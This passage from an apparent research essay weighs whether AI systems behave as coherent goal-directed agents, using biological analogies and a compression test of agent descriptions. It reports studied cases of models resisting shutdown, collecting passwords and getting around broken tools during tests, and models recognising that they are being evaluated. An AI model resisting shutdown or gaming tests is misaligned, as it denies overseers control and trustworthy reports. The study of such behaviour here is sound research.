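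*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no human or other animal behaves like a consistent utility maximizer, and that deep learning is unlikely to produce one. In a survey included in a study by Hägele and colleagues, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and a simple creature may seem coherent because it can do few things.

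They may also be impressions of the wrong quality. A commenter on RobertM's critique suggests that Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable now. The commenter distinguishes relative coherence, which is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, from absolute coherence, which is how much the system can coordinate towards a goal. A growing company can lose relative coherence while gaining absolute coherence. Forecasts of catastrophe depend mainly on absolute coherence, since a badly organized system could still overpower a well-organized but much weaker one.

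Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that coherence comes easily. A language model's state changes with each word it writes, and almost none of the possible systems of this kind steadily optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replies, with an argument he got from Claude, that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the study, agrees that nearly every useful property is rare in this sense and takes work to achieve. He adds that AI companies are trying to reduce total error, without putting meaningful pressure on how it divides into consistent and random mistakes. Companies can therefore train for success on long tasks without determining whether the remaining failures will be consistent or random.

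Each position would be in trouble if certain results appeared:

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Strong optimization removes predictable inconsistencies | Inconsistencies that people can easily predict, and that clearly cost reward, survive heavy training on the tasks where they cost it |
| Greater capability does not bring coherence | As systems improve, their choices stop depending on wording and order, and they pursue the same outcomes across very different tasks |
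| Training does not produce a survival drive by default | Systems resist shutdown when they have no task to finish, even if they have learned little from text about self-preservation |
| Long tasks reward general goal pursuit | Training on longer tasks makes systems more successful but no more likely to get around obstacles or gather resources |

Experiments have not settled any of these disputes. Most consistency tests present models with choices that have no consequences for them, so they do not directly test what strong optimization removes.

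### Copies, new versions and stories

AI systems are easier to study than animals in some ways. Biologists cannot observe the same great tit twice under exactly the same conditions, but Google DeepMind could run the same model 1,000 times on one prompt. Repeated runs let researchers separate random variation from differences between individuals, which biologists often struggle to do. Averages can still mislead, as they did with model neurons and with language models' moral judgments.

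Researchers with access to a model can also read all its parameters, whereas a fly's connectome leaves out the properties of each neuron's channels. They can even change the model's internal activity during a test, as some did to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. But more detail does not guarantee better predictions, as the detailed models of mouse neurons showed.

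The speed of AI development makes some biological lessons harder to apply. Optimality models made their best predictions about bacteria that had spent hundreds of generations under steady conditions. AI developers may change a system's data, rewards and surrounding software within months, so it may never settle at an optimum. A rate of misbehaviour measured in one model can soon be out of date. A relationship between conditions and behaviour may last longer. If models resist shutdown only when it interrupts their work, for example, researchers can test whether that still holds for each new model.

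Foraging theory does not affect how great tits forage, but text about AI can affect how language models behave, because they learn from it. That text includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a forecast can help to cause the behaviour it describes. A model's resistance to shutdown is therefore weaker evidence for instrumental reasoning than it would be if the model had never encountered the idea. Researchers can address this by changing the training text, as Kutasov and colleagues did with stories about well-behaved AIs.

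Developers also choose what to train for, so they can look up the reward. In this respect, AI training is more like the glycerol experiment than evolution in the wild. The reward may still favour something they did not intend, just as OpenAI's rewards favoured getting around broken tools. Developers can also train a model on scenarios like the tests, as Anthropic did, so a forecaster needs to know which tests resemble the model's training.

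### When does it help to call a system an agent?

These differences make it hard to decide in general whether AI systems are agents. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) proposes the more practical question of how well calling something an agent predicts its behaviour. This builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict some things by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. For Hallgren, calling something an agent compresses a description of its behaviour.

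His first example is a slime mould that finds the shortest route to food through a maze. A control theorist can describe the density ρᵢ of material in each tube i with

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + βΣⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ* is a target density, the sum covers the neighbouring tubes, and α and β set how strongly the tube responds to its target and its neighbours. This description contains no plan and no memory beyond the present state. A developmental biologist might instead treat each region of the mould as pursuing its own goal, which Hallgren thinks better captures how the mould adapts to new disturbances. He considers neither description simply wrong, because they suit different predictions.

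By the same approach, a model of an agent needs memory when present observations leave out something that matters, and strategic reasoning when the result depends on other agents' choices. Biologists can explain the success of antibiotic-resistant bacterial colonies without any planning, even though the colonies can look like armies with scouts and defenders. Biologists assume only that each strategy spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

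Hallgren does not test his approach, and some of its details are doubtful. For instance, he holds that memory implies goals, but a hard disk has memory and no goals. His central idea is still useful, and an invented example shows how it could apply to AI. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 100 of 200 runs. Recording whether it resisted takes 200 bits, one per run. Now suppose we add the rule that the model resists only when shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and stating this rule takes 30 bits. If the rule is right in 95% of runs, recording the exceptions takes about 57 more bits, for a total of about 87. The agent description is then worth using because it shortens the record. If the rule is right in only 60% of runs, the total is about 224 bits, which is longer than the record without it.

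The rule should also predict behaviour better than rival explanations do, such as the model playing a character or following the most emphatic instruction. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, describing the models as agents that wanted to pass the test explains why they collected passwords and why the impossible tasks took up most of their discussions. It is less clear that adding a lasting goal of their own to this description would improve the prediction. If the same phrases change a model's behaviour in opposite directions in two different prompts, a description of how the model responds to wording may predict its behaviour better.

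Biologists can treat a bacterium as if it were an agent without believing that it wants anything. But a description that works for familiar cases can fail for new ones. Two explanations of an AI system's behavior may predict the results of today's shutdown tests equally well but make different predictions about a far more powerful system. To choose between them safely, researchers need ordinary situations where the predictions already differ, such as a shutdown when another copy of the system is ready to finish the work.
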